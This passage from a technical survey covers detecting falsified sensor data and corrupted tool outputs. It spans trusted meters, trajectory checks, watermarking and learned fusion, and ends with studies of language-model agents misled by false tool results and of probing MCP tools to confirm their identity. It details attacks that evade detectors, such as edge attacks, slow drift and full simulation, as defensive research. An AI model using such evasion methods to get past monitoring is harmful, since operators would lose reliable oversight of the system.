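A *trusted component* is one that the defender assumes the attacker can't alter. Suppose thermometer one is trusted and the other nine all read 3.3 degrees too high. The difference between thermometer one and the mean of the nine has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/9), so the score is 3.13. One trusted thermometer helps about as much as a prior with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Unlike the prior, it still works on an unusually warm day and becomes more useful as readings accumulate. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 readings from each thermometer gives the same score for a shift of 0.66 degrees.

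When the state has several unknowns, one trusted component is not enough to rule out unobservable attacks. If only the meter for the total is trusted on the three-meter power line, an attacker can add 3 to the first branch reading and subtract 3 from the second, and the branches still sum to the total. By the removal theorem from the section on attack limits, the trusted components rule out all such attacks exactly when they determine the state by themselves, so the power line needs two trusted meters.

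The choice of component matters too. Belabbas and Chen (2019), in *Optimal sensor design for secure cyber-physical systems*, study how to design one secure sensor to maximize its chance of revealing corruption in another sensor's output. They derive a condition that the best design must meet and solve it exactly in a particular case.

A power grid may have too many unknowns for its operator to secure enough meters. Morgenstern, Dabush and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems*, therefore combine secured meters with a prior on the grid's state. The state consists of the voltage angles at the buses, and connected buses usually have similar angles. Their test looks for the state x and corruption a that minimise

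(z − Hx − a)ᵀR⁻¹(z − Hx − a) + μ₁xᵀBx + μ₂‖a_Λ‖²

The first term measures how badly the readings fit, where R is the covariance matrix of the noise. The second sums the squared angle differences between connected buses, giving more weight to strongly coupled ones. The third penalises a_Λ, the corruption attributed to the secured meters, but still allows it because a secured meter can break down. The test is a generalised likelihood ratio test with these penalties added.

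In simulations of a standard 57-bus grid, the operator had secured 80 measurements, 36% of the total. The attacker changed the apparent state of one bus without affecting any secured measurement. The chi-square test did no better than chance. Using the locations of the secured meters in addition to smoothness raised the detection probability by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

If an unobservable attack is still possible, the secured meters read the same under the true and the false state. Morgenstern and colleagues show that their test can't detect such an attack without the smoothness term. The secured meters help by narrowing down where the corruption could be. The simulated attack was also easy for a smoothness test to detect, because changing a single bus creates a sharp difference from its neighbours. An attacker who controls more meters could reduce that difference by spreading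 the change over a whole district.

### Checking readings against a predicted path

The recent past can give a much sharper prior than long-term records. If the room's temperature usually changes by about 0.2 degrees between readings, and the last estimate came from ten uncorrupted thermometers, the next mean should be within about 0.5 degrees of the last one. A sudden shift of 3.3 degrees in all ten thermometers would score 6.7 and be almost impossible to miss.

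Fang and colleagues, whose radar attacker appeared in the first section, build a detector on this idea. It is meant to protect any program that estimates a changing state from sensors, including machine-learning programs with no explicit noise model. The defender assumes no limit on how many sensors the attacker can corrupt.

The first stage is anomaly detection. A model trained on clean sensor records learns what possible paths look like, and the system discards any sensor whose record doesn't resemble one. This stage has a serious gap, because a false path can also be a possible one. If a car is driving along one street and the corrupted sensors report a normal drive along another, their records look fine. Fang and colleagues give the example of shifting a path by 3,970 metres, roughly the width of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania.

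The second stage checks whether each sensor follows the actual path:

1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses previously accepted readings to predict what an honest sensor should report now.
2. The system subtracts this prediction from each sensor's reading.
3. It keeps the sensor only if the difference lies in an interval that contains a chosen share β of the differences in clean training data, for example 99.9%.

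The system doesn't decide by majority vote, so if 40 of 50 sensors report a false path, it can reject all 40 and use the other ten.

An attacker who knows the interval can place every false reading just inside one edge of it. Fang and colleagues call this the edge attack and show that it is the worst possible attack on the simple version. Their extended version therefore also sorts the accepted differences into a histogram and compares each bar with an upper limit, chosen so that a clean bar stays below it with probability α. If a bar is too high, the system discards just enough of that bar's sensors to bring it down to the limit.

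The worst attack on the extended version fills the space under those limits, starting with the most damaging bars. Once these are full, additional corrupted sensors can only add less damaging values, and eventually they do no more harm than noise. Because the researchers know the worst attack for each version, they can calculate the damage directly instead of trying many attacks to find the worst.

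### How well the check works

All the experiments use 192 vehicle paths from a traffic simulator, with independent noise added for each sensor. The researchers compared the results with those of an ideal estimator that is given the list of corrupted sensors and ignores them. When the attacker didn't know about the check and made the readings of 40 of 50 sensors follow other random routes, the simple version's results matched the ideal estimator's to every digit reported.

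The next table shows results against informed attackers who also choose the most damaging sensors to corrupt. Errors are in multiples of one sensor's noise standard deviation, converted from the paper's scale using the error of the mean of 50 honest sensors (1/√50, or about 0.14).

| Method and attack | No attack | 20 of 50 corrupted | 40 of 50 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal estimator | 0.14 | 0.65 | 1.39 |
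| Simple version (β = 99.9%), edge attack | 0.14 | 2.57 | 5.24 |
| Extended version (α = 90%, β = 99.9%), edge attack | 0.14 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Extended version (α = 80%, β = 80%), its worst attack | 0.26 | 1.61 | 2.81 |
| Extended version (α = 60%, β = 80%), its worst attack | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Even the ideal estimator gets worse, because the attacker corrupts the sensors whose noise would have offset the noise in the others. When 40 sensors are corrupted, the extended version in the last row does better than the ideal estimator because it also discards extreme honest readings.

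The result in the third row looks nearly perfect, but the edge attack isn't the worst one for the extended version, so the last two rows are a fairer guide to how well it works. Protecting against the worst attack roughly doubles the error when there is no attack. Fang and colleagues call this increase slight, and it probably is for a car that knows its position to within a centimetre.

They also compared the simple version with a sparse method that looks for a few corrupted sensors in recorded data. The corruption added a constant about a million times larger than the noise. With 40 of 50 sensors corrupted, the sparse method's error was about 77% of that constant, close to the 80% that a plain average of all 50 would have given. A second method, which also assumes a limited number of attacked sensors, failed in the same way. The simple version again matched the ideal estimator.

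Fang and colleagues explain that the sparse method wasn't designed for so many corruptions. That explains the result for 40 corrupted sensors out of 50, where the ten uncorrupted ones look like the outliers, but not the result for ten corrupted sensors, where the sparse method was off by about 19.5% of the constant and a plain average by 20%. A median would have been off by less than one noise standard deviation in that case. The sparse method seems to have rejected almost nothing in either case, so we can learn little from the comparison about how well sparse methods handle a corrupted minority.

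### What replaces the attack limit

The method needs no limit on the number of corrupted sensors, but the training data for the anomaly detector, the predictor and the histogram limits must all be free of attacks. The data must also cover everything uncorrupted sensors might report, or the system will reject genuine readings on an unfamiliar route. Fang and colleagues leave attacks on the training data to future work.

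The system also needs protection at startup. There are no accepted readings yet on which to base the first prediction, and Fang and colleagues do not discuss where it comes from. Suppose an attacker already controls 40 of the 50 sensors when the car is switched on, and all 40 report the same false position. If the system takes its starting point from the median, it starts from that false position, and the ten uncorrupted sensors fail the check at the next step.

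At least some sensors must also remain uncorrupted. Every experiment left at least ten of the 50 sensors uncorrupted. An attacker who controls all 50 can reproduce the whole expected histogram around a path that slowly diverges from the true one, with no uncorrupted readings left to correct the prediction.

Slow drift is a problem even with honest sensors present. Each accepted false reading slightly moves the next prediction, which makes the next false reading acceptable. The researchers tested this with 40 of 50 sensors corrupted, always pushing in the same direction, and the settings α = 60% and β = 80%:

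| Length of record | Average error, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 150 steps | 1.2 |
| 70,000 steps | 1.8 |
| 300,000 steps | 3.8 |

Fang and colleagues describe this as only a slight increase, but their experiments take one reading per millisecond, so 300,000 steps last five minutes. The three figures fit a steady drift of about one noise standard deviation per minute, with no sign of levelling off. If it continued for an hour, the error would exceed 50 standard deviations. Prediction is also easy at this rate, because a car's speed can hardly change in a millisecond. The researchers looked for suitable measured data but found none.

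Thermometers sampled once a minute would have the same weakness. An attacker who controls all ten and adds 0.01 degrees a minute shifts the readings by 3.3 degrees in five and a half hours, and no single step looks unusual. To stop the drift, the operator needs a reference that doesn't depend on accepted readings. For example, a daily check with a trusted thermometer limits the drift to whatever the attacker can add in a day.

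An operator who stops accepting any readings can't rely on predictions for long. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who study recovery from sensor attacks, point out that prediction errors accumulate. If the room's temperature changes by a random 0.2 degrees per step, a prediction made 100 steps ahead has a standard deviation of about 2 degrees. A 3.3-degree shift in all ten thermometers then has a score of only 1.6. An attacker could therefore start with obviously false readings, wait until the prediction is imprecise, and then switch to plausible false ones.

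### Watermarks

An attacker can easily make every sensor look normal by replaying old readings. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that before each attack on Iran's centrifuges, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then played them back in a loop while the machines ran too fast. The automatic alarms didn't go off because the replayed values were real earlier readings. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) cites a result that, under some stability conditions, a residual test detects replayed readings no more often than it raises false alarms.

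A defender who can act on the system can recognise old readings that are replayed. Suppose a controller heats a room and adds a small, secret random amount, called a *watermark*, to the heating at every step. Uncorrupted thermometers will show the effect of the current watermark, so a recording from yesterday can be recognised because it shows the effect of a different one.

For a single temperature x, the model is

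x_{t+1} = g x_t + b(u_t + q_t) + w_{t+1}

where g is the fraction of the temperature that carries over, u_t the planned heating, q_t the watermark and w the natural disturbance. The sensor reports z_t, which may be false. The controller computes

y_{t+1} = z_{t+1} − g z_t − b u_t

which should equal bq_t + w_{t+1} if the sensor is honest. Satchidanandan and Kumar propose two tests on long-run averages. The average of (y − bq)² must equal σ_w², the variance of the disturbance. The average of y² must equal σ_w² + b²σ_q², where σ_q² is the variance of the watermark.

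They prove that a false sensor can pass both tests only if its distortion has zero average power. Let v = y − bq − w be the distortion. The argument has three steps:

1. The first test requires the average of v² + 2vw to be zero.
2. Together with the first test, the second requires the average of vq to be zero, so the distortion must be uncorrelated with the watermark.
3. The sensor can observe only the sum bq + w. Its best estimate of w is β(bq + w), where β = σ_w²/(σ_w² + b²σ_q²). The average of vw must therefore equal β times the average of v(bq + w). Since the average of vq is zero and β is less than 1, the average of vw must also be zero. By step 1, so must the average of v².

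Without a watermark, β is 1 and the last step fails. The theorem does not require any honest sensors, and Satchidanandan and Kumar extend it to systems with several sensors that collude.

A drawback of the watermark is that it increases the temperature's variance. If its effect on the temperature is half the size of the natural disturbance, the increase is 25%. A sensor that simulates the room without access to the watermark then also raises the average in the first test by 25%. Detecting that rise 90% of the time, with 5% false alarms, takes about 340 readings. A likelihood ratio test that compares y with the exact watermark needs only about 34. Halving the watermark reduces the extra variance to 6% but raises the number of readings the likelihood ratio test needs to about 137.

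The guarantee covers only averages over infinite time, so it allows a large but brief distortion, whose average power is zero. The defender must also know the system's equations, keep the watermark secret and have an honest controller and a secure network. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) shows that persistent disturbances, such as a steady wind on a vehicle, can make the tests less accurate. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) notes that the earlier watermarking work it reviews kept the actuators out of the attacker's reach, and studies what happens when they are vulnerable. Watermarking "is only designed to detect an attack" (*A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing*, 2020), so the operator still needs a way to respond.

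Watermarks have worked outside simulations. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) found that several detectors performed similarly by its measure of what an attacker could achieve, but on a real system only watermarking could detect a certain class of attacks. In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020), a watermark quickly and repeatedly detected replayed readings while vehicles followed a path. *DynaMark* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to watermarks for machine-tool controllers. Watermarks don't help a system that only observes. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues rule them out for their pedestrian counters because a city can't make people walk in a secret pattern.

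### Varying the system or coding its messages

The defender can also vary how the sensors respond. Weerakkody and Sinopoli propose switching the system's equations at random among a list of settings. The defender and the physical system share the secret seed of a random number generator, so the defender knows the current setting. The attacker may know the list but not the order.

For example, suppose each thermometer's amplifier multiplies its reading by either 1 or 1.2, following a secret sequence. At 20 degrees it should output 20 or 24. An attacker who adds 3.3 after the amplifier produces 23.3 or 27.3, which the defender converts back to 23.3 and 22.75 degrees. These would match if the temperature were steady, so the defender can identify that thermometer as corrupted without comparing it with any other.

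This removes the need for an honest majority. To handle q corrupted sensors, Weerakkody and Sinopoli require that the system's state can still be estimated after removing any q sensors, instead of any 2q. For ten thermometers, that would raise the number of identifiable corruptions from four to nine. With noise, their method identifies attacks that would make the estimation error grow without limit, but it can miss smaller ones.

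The method fails if the attacker can read the true output before changing it. Multiplying every output by 1.165 turns 20 and 24 into 23.3 and 27.96, which both convert back to 23.3 degrees. Weerakkody and Sinopoli acknowledge this weakness and assume that the attacker can add to the readings but cannot see them.

Coding protects messages between components. In *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks*, Huang, Polycarpou and colleagues (2025) study sensors that exchange estimates of the same changing state. The attacker they consider knows every parameter and can read all the messages. Under conditions they derive, this attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit while every residual keeps exactly the distribution it has without an attack.

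Their first defence compares neighbouring sensors' estimates directly, which stops most but not all of these attacks. The second transforms each message with a coding matrix that changes over time, so an attacker who doesn't know the current matrix can't inject a false sequence undetected. Coding every channel would take a lot of resources, so Huang and colleagues give a procedure for finding the channels that need it most. However, coding protects a reading only after the sensor has encoded it, so it can't detect a false reading caused by someone warming the thermometer with a hairdryer.

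### The attack that no test can detect

An attacker who controls every input the detector receives, and who knows the model and any secrets the defender uses, can ignore the real readings and simulate the system. For the heated room, Satchidanandan and Kumar describe a sensor that starts from an invented temperature, applies the heating commands to it using the correct equations, and adds its own random disturbance. Its readings have exactly the same distribution as an uncorrupted sensor's.

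A test's decision depends only on its inputs, so if false and honest inputs have the same distribution, the test's detection probability equals its false-alarm probability. More computing power or a better learning algorithm can't change this.

The defender can still limit the damage, because the attacker must invent a state that the prior allows to remain undetectable. If the room's temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the attacker draws a false temperature from the same distribution, the typical error is √2, or about 1.4 degrees. If the standard deviation is 3 degrees, the typical error is about 4.2 degrees.

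A watermark prevents the simulation only while it stays secret. An attacker who takes over the controller as well as the sensors can read the watermark and include its effect in the invented temperatures. Detecting that attack requires a measurement the attacker doesn't control, such as one that someone takes in the room with their own thermometer.

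## Applying the tests to learned sensor fusion and to agents' tools

All the tests so far start from equations that convert the state of the world into readings. An engineer can write those equations for thermometers and power meters, but nobody can write down a matrix H that converts a street scene into camera pixels, and a search tool that answers "yes" has no numerical residual. For such components, the defender has to learn from clean examples how uncorrupted outputs relate to one another.

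### Predicting one sensor from the others

A defender can compute something equivalent to the residual without H. Thermometer ten has a residual of 2.97 degrees and a visible fraction of 0.9. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.3 degrees, which is the gap between that thermometer and the average of the other nine. A rescaled residual is therefore the error in predicting one component from the rest. For cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), a neural network can learn to make the prediction:

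rᵢ = fᵢ(zᵢ) − gᵢ(features of the other sensors)

Here fᵢ compresses the raw output of sensor i into a short list of numbers, its *features*, and gᵢ predicts those features from the other sensors' features. If the lidar reports a solid surface 20 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the residual is large.

*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) applies this idea to machines. The method trains a network on healthy data to reconstruct one type of sensor data from the others, and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Conventional designs reconstruct each sensor's data from itself. Such a design would accept a replayed recording, but prediction from the other sensors can expose it if they show something different today. (The method targets machine faults, which don't try to stay hidden.)

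The threshold has to come from clean recordings too, because the defender has no noise model to simulate. *Tureis* (2026), a system that finds failed sensors in smart homes, sets each sensor's threshold to the largest residual that sensor produced on clean validation data. If the recorded time windows were independent, the residual from a new clean window would exceed the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm probability of 0.1% per sensor would therefore require 999 clean windows, and the probability of a false alarm from at least one of 30 sensors could still reach 3%. Tureis smooths the residuals over time before comparing them with the threshold, which makes false alarms rarer but can hide a brief fault. Neither the choice of threshold nor the smoothing helps with conditions missing from the recordings, such as the first snowfall.

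As with two thermometers, disagreement between a camera and a radar doesn't show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes using this disagreement as a warning signal in future systems. In its experiments, attacks on the camera did much more damage than attacks on the radar, because current fusion models rely heavily on camera features. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, describes similar cases in which an attacker corrupted a fused estimate by spoofing only its dominant sensor. The two sensitive sensors in the earlier example influenced the least-squares estimate in a similar way.

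With three or more sensors, a network can learn to identify the one that disagrees with the others. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) adds such a network, with one output for each sensor and one for "all consistent". It is a learned counterpart of the k = 1 test and has no output for two corrupted sensors.

### Delayed streams and matching false objects

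An attacker can also change when readings arrive without changing their values. A car's fusion software pairs each camera image with the lidar scan from the same moment. If an attacker delays one stream by a tenth of a second, an oncoming car moving at 30 metres per second appears 3 metres from its position in the other stream.

*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for such delays. The detector learns camera and lidar features that change smoothly over time, and then applies dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence in time to find its best match with another. The misalignment score goes up if the best match pairs camera images with lidar scans from different moments.

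Shahriar and colleagues tested the detector on KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It was 0.95 for attacks on the camera alone or the lidar alone, and 0.92 for most attacks on both. The detection rate also depends on the false-alarm probability. If clean and attacked scores were Gaussian with the same spread, an area of 0.95 would mean detecting about 75% of attacks at a false-alarm probability of 5%, but only 22% at 0.1%. A car that runs the test ten times a second needs a false-alarm probability of 0.1% or lower. Shahriar and colleagues do report low false-positive rates across several fusion models.

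If an attacker makes both sensors report the same false object, their features agree and the residual stays small. This is the counterpart in learned fusion of an unobservable attack. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulated such attacks on 400 KITTI scenes, and they deceived a perception model 85.5% of the time.

A physical prediction can sometimes provide independent evidence that the sensors can't. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) considers a language model that directs drones and may receive false features from one software module. The defence recalculates one feature from the planned flight path and the sensors' fixed positions, which the suspect module can't change. It predicts another, a sensor's remaining energy, by subtracting the energy used since the last known value. Under the paper's assumptions, an attacker who scales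 the first feature can inflate it by only about 2% without detection, and this margin shrinks as noise decreases.

### Likelihoods for tools that give answers

Software tools often return a label or a sentence instead of a measurement, so the defender first sorts the outputs into a fixed set of possible answers. A table of error rates then replaces both H and the Gaussian noise. For tool d, the entry M_d(y, o) is the probability that the tool reports o when the truth is y. The defender can fill in the table by asking the tool questions with known answers.

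If honest tools make mistakes independently, the likelihood of a set of answers is

P(answers | truth y) = the product of M_d(y, o_d) over all tools d

Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted vote. On a yes-or-no question, a tool with accuracy p gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.9 when p is 95%.

Now suppose an attacker controls the tools in a set S. Their answers follow the attacker's strategy, so the likelihood becomes

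P(answers | y, S) = P(answers of S | y, strategy) × the product of M_d(y, o_d) over the tools outside S

A generalised likelihood ratio test fits the strategy that makes the observed answers most likely. That strategy produces them with probability 1, so the first factor equals 1 and can be dropped. As with the thermometers, fitting the best corruption to S is the same as leaving S out.

For example, suppose four tools, each 95% accurate, answer a question whose two possible answers, A and B, are equally likely beforehand. Three return A and one returns B.

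| Explanation | Best-fitting truth | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No tool is corrupted | A | 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.043 |
| The attacker controls the tool that said B | A | 0.95³ = 0.857 |
| The attacker controls the three that said A | B | 0.95 |

Both attacks fit the answers almost equally well, and about 20 times better than honest tools do. This is weak evidence of corruption, because four honest tools split three to one on 17% of questions and two to two on another 1.4%. An alarm at every disagreement would have a false-alarm probability of about 19%, and an alarm only at even splits would have one of 1.4%. With a single question, no threshold gives a probability between these two.

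To choose between A and B, the defender needs to know how likely the break-ins are. Suppose the three tools that said A have the same supplier. With probability q an attacker controls all three, and then they always report the wrong answer. If the truth is A, the controlled tools would have said B, so only honest tools could have produced these answers. If the truth is B, there are two ways to get them: all three honest tools erred, or the attacker controls them and the fourth tool is right. The two truths are equally likely when

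(1 − q) × 0.95³ × 0.05 = (1 − q) × 0.05³ × 0.95 + q × 0.95

which gives q = 4.3%.

| Probability q of joint control | Odds after three say A and one says B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 361 to 1 for A |
| 0.1% | 40 to 1 for A |
| 1% | 4.4 to 1 for A |
| 4.3% | Even |
| 10% | 2.5 to 1 for B |

The balance point is close to 5% because the defender is comparing two rare events: an honest mistake by the fourth tool and a takeover of the other three. If the fourth tool were 99% accurate, the balance point would fall to about 0.9%. Adding more tools from the same supplier doesn't help. If ten of them report A and one independent tool reports B, the balance point is about 3%, lower than with three. Ten honest tools would all be right only 60% of the time, so their agreement is slight evidence of joint control.

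Asking more questions exposes an attacker who always lies. The fourth tool is outvoted three to one on 4.3% of questions if all four are honest, and on 95% if the other three always lie. But if the three lie on only one question in twenty, the rate rises only to 8.8%, and the defender needs about 240 questions to detect the change 90% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. A fourth tool whose accuracy had slipped to 90% would produce nearly the same pattern, so the defender would still have to find out whether the fault lay with that tool or the other three.

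### Learning error rates from agreement

Often nobody has questions with known answers for every tool. The statisticians Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate the error tables from the answers alone:

1. Guess the true answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each tool's error table as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to tools that seem reliable.
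4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

A simple case shows why agreement carries this information. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and write cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is the accuracy of tool i. A perfect tool has c = 1 and a coin toss has c = 0. If two tools err independently, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is cᵢcⱼ. Call this ρᵢⱼ. With three tools,

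c₁² = ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ / ρ₂₃

Tools that are 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of questions and disagree on 9.5%, so each ρ is 0.81. Without using any known answers, the formula gives c₁² = 0.81, so c₁ = 0.9 and the accuracy is 95%.

However, the square root could also be −0.9, because tools that are each wrong 95% of the time agree with one another as often as tools that are each right 95% of the time. The method chooses the sign by assuming that most tools are better than chance, which is false when a majority collude. Suppose three of four tools always report the wrong answer and the fourth is right 95% of the time. The three always agree with one another and agree with the fourth only 5% of the time. Three perfect tools and one that is wrong 95% of the time would produce the same pattern of agreement. Starting from a majority vote, the method settles on this second explanation, and asking more questions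 increases its confidence in the mistake. With two corrupted tools out of four, two opposite explanations still fit equally well, and the result depends on the starting guess and any prior information.

### Four intrusion detectors and a language model

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) compared these voting rules with language models that read the tools' reports. The task was to sort network connections into six families, one benign and five kinds of attack, using a corrected version of the public dataset CIC-IDS2017. Two of the four tools were forests of decision trees that made at most three errors per 100,000 connections. The third, a small decision tree standing in for hand-written rules, was 99.3% accurate. The fourth, an isolation forest, reported only whether a connection looked anomalous and was 81.3% accurate.

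Zhang corrupted between zero and three detectors and made them all support the same false label. The corrupted detectors reported attacks as benign and benign connections as a randomly chosen attack. Each false report carried a confidence score typical of that detector's correct answers, so the score did not show that the report was false. Zhang tested both persistent corruption, where the same detectors stayed corrupted for a block of connections, and sporadic corruption, where new ones were drawn for each connection.

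The proposed defence adds a check that doesn't use the detectors' outputs. For a connection x and a candidate family y, it computes

T(x, y) = distance from x to the nearest known example of any other family / distance from x to the nearest known example of y

A value of T above 1 means that x is closer to known examples of y than to those of any other family. The defence accepts the detectors' equal-weight vote if the check supports it and at most one detector dissents. Otherwise it escalates the case. A fixed rule can then choose whichever of the two leading families has the higher T, or abstain if neither exceeds 1. Alternatively, a language model can decide after reading the reports and the check.

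The table gives accuracy in percent, with abstentions counted as errors. Ranges cover persistent and sporadic corruption.

| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 71–72 | 28–31 | 0 |
| Vote weighted by reported confidence | 100 | 99 | 45–46 | 0 |
| Vote weighted by measured reliability | 100 | 98 | 53–55 | 7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 100 | 87–100 | 45–84 | 0 |
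| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, reports only | 100 | 64–72 | 29–34 | 7–8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, reports only | 97 | 50–54 | 16–21 | 0 |
| Reliability-weighted vote with the check as fifth voter | 100 | 100 | 86–87 | 53–54 |
| Check, then fixed rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80–83 |
| Check, then Qwen2.5 | 100 | 100 | 91–92 | 87–88 |
| Check, then Llama 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 89–90 | 84 |
| Nearest known example alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

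The log-odds weights roughly explain the reliability-weighted result with two corrupted detectors. The two forests have weights above 10, the small tree about 5 and the isolation forest about 1.5. The honest pair outweighs the corrupted pair if it consists of both forests or of one forest and the small tree. That is three of the six possible pairs, or 50%, close to the 53–55% that Zhang measured.

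Dawid–Skene estimation was 100% accurate when the same single detector stayed corrupted, but only 45% accurate when two stayed corrupted. Zhang gave it a prior from clean data worth 50 imaginary connections per family, but each test batch held up to 5,000 real ones. The method ended up rating the corrupted pair as almost perfectly reliable.

Language models that read only the reports did worse than the weighted votes. With one or two corrupted detectors they mostly abstained, and with three they adopted the false label on roughly 40% to 50% of connections. Asking them to reason step by step raised Llama's accuracy to 86–88% with one corrupted detector, but made both models adopt the false label more often with three. When they adopted a false label, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed.

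The language models also handled disagreement among uncorrupted detectors badly. On 300 connections where these detectors disagreed, reliability-weighted voting and Dawid–Skene were at least 99% accurate, while Llama abstained on 63%. In a separate test, raising the stated confidence of one corrupted detector from 0.5 to 0.99 increased Qwen's abstentions from 1% to 13%, but did not make Qwen adopt the false label more often. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen abstained more than the 7-billion-parameter version at every confidence level. An attacker who only wants to stop an investigation can therefore do so with one confident false report.

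Zhang's first version of the defence weighted the detectors by estimated reliability before choosing which families to check, and it was less accurate than the version with equal weights. With two persistently corrupted detectors, the first version escalated only 58% of connections, and the true family was among the two candidates in 60% of those cases. With equal weights, the defence escalated every connection, and the true family was a candidate in 99.5% of cases. The language models also misread the check. In all 307 escalated cases where they adopted the false label, the check favoured the true family, yet 88% of their explanations cited the check as support for the false one.

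The dataset made the check easy. As the last row of the table shows, the nearest known example gave the right answer every time, even with the detectors ignored. In a more informative experiment, between 5% and 30% of the reference examples had wrong labels, which lowered the accuracy of the check alone to between 90% and 59%. With at most one corrupted detector, the defence then made the same errors as the check, even when all four detectors were right, while counting the check as a fifth vote kept accuracy at 98% or more. With three corrupted detectors, the defence with a language model did better, reaching between 81% and 52%, compared with between 27% and 7% for the five-way vote. The better design therefore depends on whether the defender expects more errors from the tools or from the check.

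Zhang's defence is a statistical detector with a threshold set on clean data, and it unnecessarily escalated 0.7% of clean test connections. Zhang tested it only on synthetic corruption that didn't adapt to the defence, using one laboratory dataset recorded in 2017. The language models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and compressed weights, and Zhang notes that larger ones may weigh evidence differently. The check doesn't depend on the tools' outputs, but it reads features of the network traffic, which an attacker can change by disguising the traffic itself.

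### Agents that receive one false result

Many agents call a single tool, so they have no second report to compare with its output. Two 2026 studies measured how vulnerable such agents are to false output and compared ways of prompting them to check it, but neither offers a statistical detector.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents questions about small data tables. A hidden program altered what a tool returned but left the table unchanged. In one case, the tool returned the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but attached it to the wrong store. An agent can find that error by rereading the table, but not by checking whether the amount is plausible.

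A GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks fell from 99% to 67%, 98% to 59% and 92% to 66% in three agent frameworks. The false result reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of runs, so the drop among exposed runs was probably larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on numerical tasks also fell, from 100% to 68% in one framework.

Tao and Yin then compared ways to recover, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and corrupting only one tool result per task. The success rate was 89% with no second attempt. It was 90% when the agent tried again with its first answer and instructions to verify it, and adding a checklist raised this to 97%. Starting over and keeping the second answer gave 100%. Restarting worked so well because the corruption had ended by then. In a controlled test, agents that received clean evidence on the second attempt were right in 95 of 96 runs, while agents whose evidence was still corrupted were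 right in none of 96.

Calling a tool a second time is much less useful when the corruption repeats. Tao and Yin found 101 runs in which an agent checked a false result and adopted it anyway, and in 78 of them every relevant check also returned corrupted evidence. In the measurement model, calling the same tool twice gives two readings from one component, which helps against a passing fault but not against a persistent attacker.

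*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested agents on 31 mathematics problems, corrupting at most one tool call in each. Without any checking policy, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 100% to 81%. A compulsory prompt to reconsider before submitting restored both to 100%. When the agents could choose whether to call a verifier, accuracy on corrupted problems stayed between 79% and 85%.

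The difference came mostly from how often the agents checked. They checked in 91% of corrupted runs under the compulsory policy, and in 69% and 75% under the two optional ones. When they checked, they were almost always right. That success rate may overstate how well checking works, because agents may check mainly when an error is obvious. In 11 of the 55 compulsory runs, the agent just repeated the same call, which now returned the true value. The problems were also easy enough to solve without the tool, so an agent that needs its tool might not recover as well. Compulsory checking wrongly rejected a correct result in 1 of 31 clean runs for each model, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm probability.

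### Comparing a tool with its own record

A tool that was honest when the operator approved it can serve as its own reference. Agents increasingly find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software that others publish. They usually choose a tool by its written description, which anyone can copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, test the tool's behaviour instead:

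1. When approving a tool, the operator sends it a bank of test inputs, or *probes*, and stores the responses.
2. Before using a tool of that description, the operator secretly picks m probes from the bank and sends them to each candidate.
3. The method removes fields that change every time, such as timestamps, and scores the difference between each response and the stored one from 0 to 1.
4. It accepts the candidate with the lowest average score, or none if that score is too high or two candidates are too close.

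This is a statistical detector with a provable error rate. Suppose there are N candidates, one of them genuine, and every false one has an expected score at least γ above the genuine one's. The method can choose wrongly only if some average is off by γ/2 or more. For m independent probes, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to 2exp(−mγ²/2) for each candidate. Adding up the chances for all N, as in the Bonferroni correction, gives a total error probability below δ if

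m > (2/γ²) × log(2N/δ)

With γ = 0.2, ten candidates and δ = 5%, this requires 300 probes. A hundred candidates require only 415, because N appears inside the logarithm. The bound allows for noisy responses. Fewer probes are enough if the genuine tool always gives the same response to a given probe, because one mismatch then rules out a candidate. A false tool that differs on 20% of inputs would pass 14 random probes about 4% of the time.

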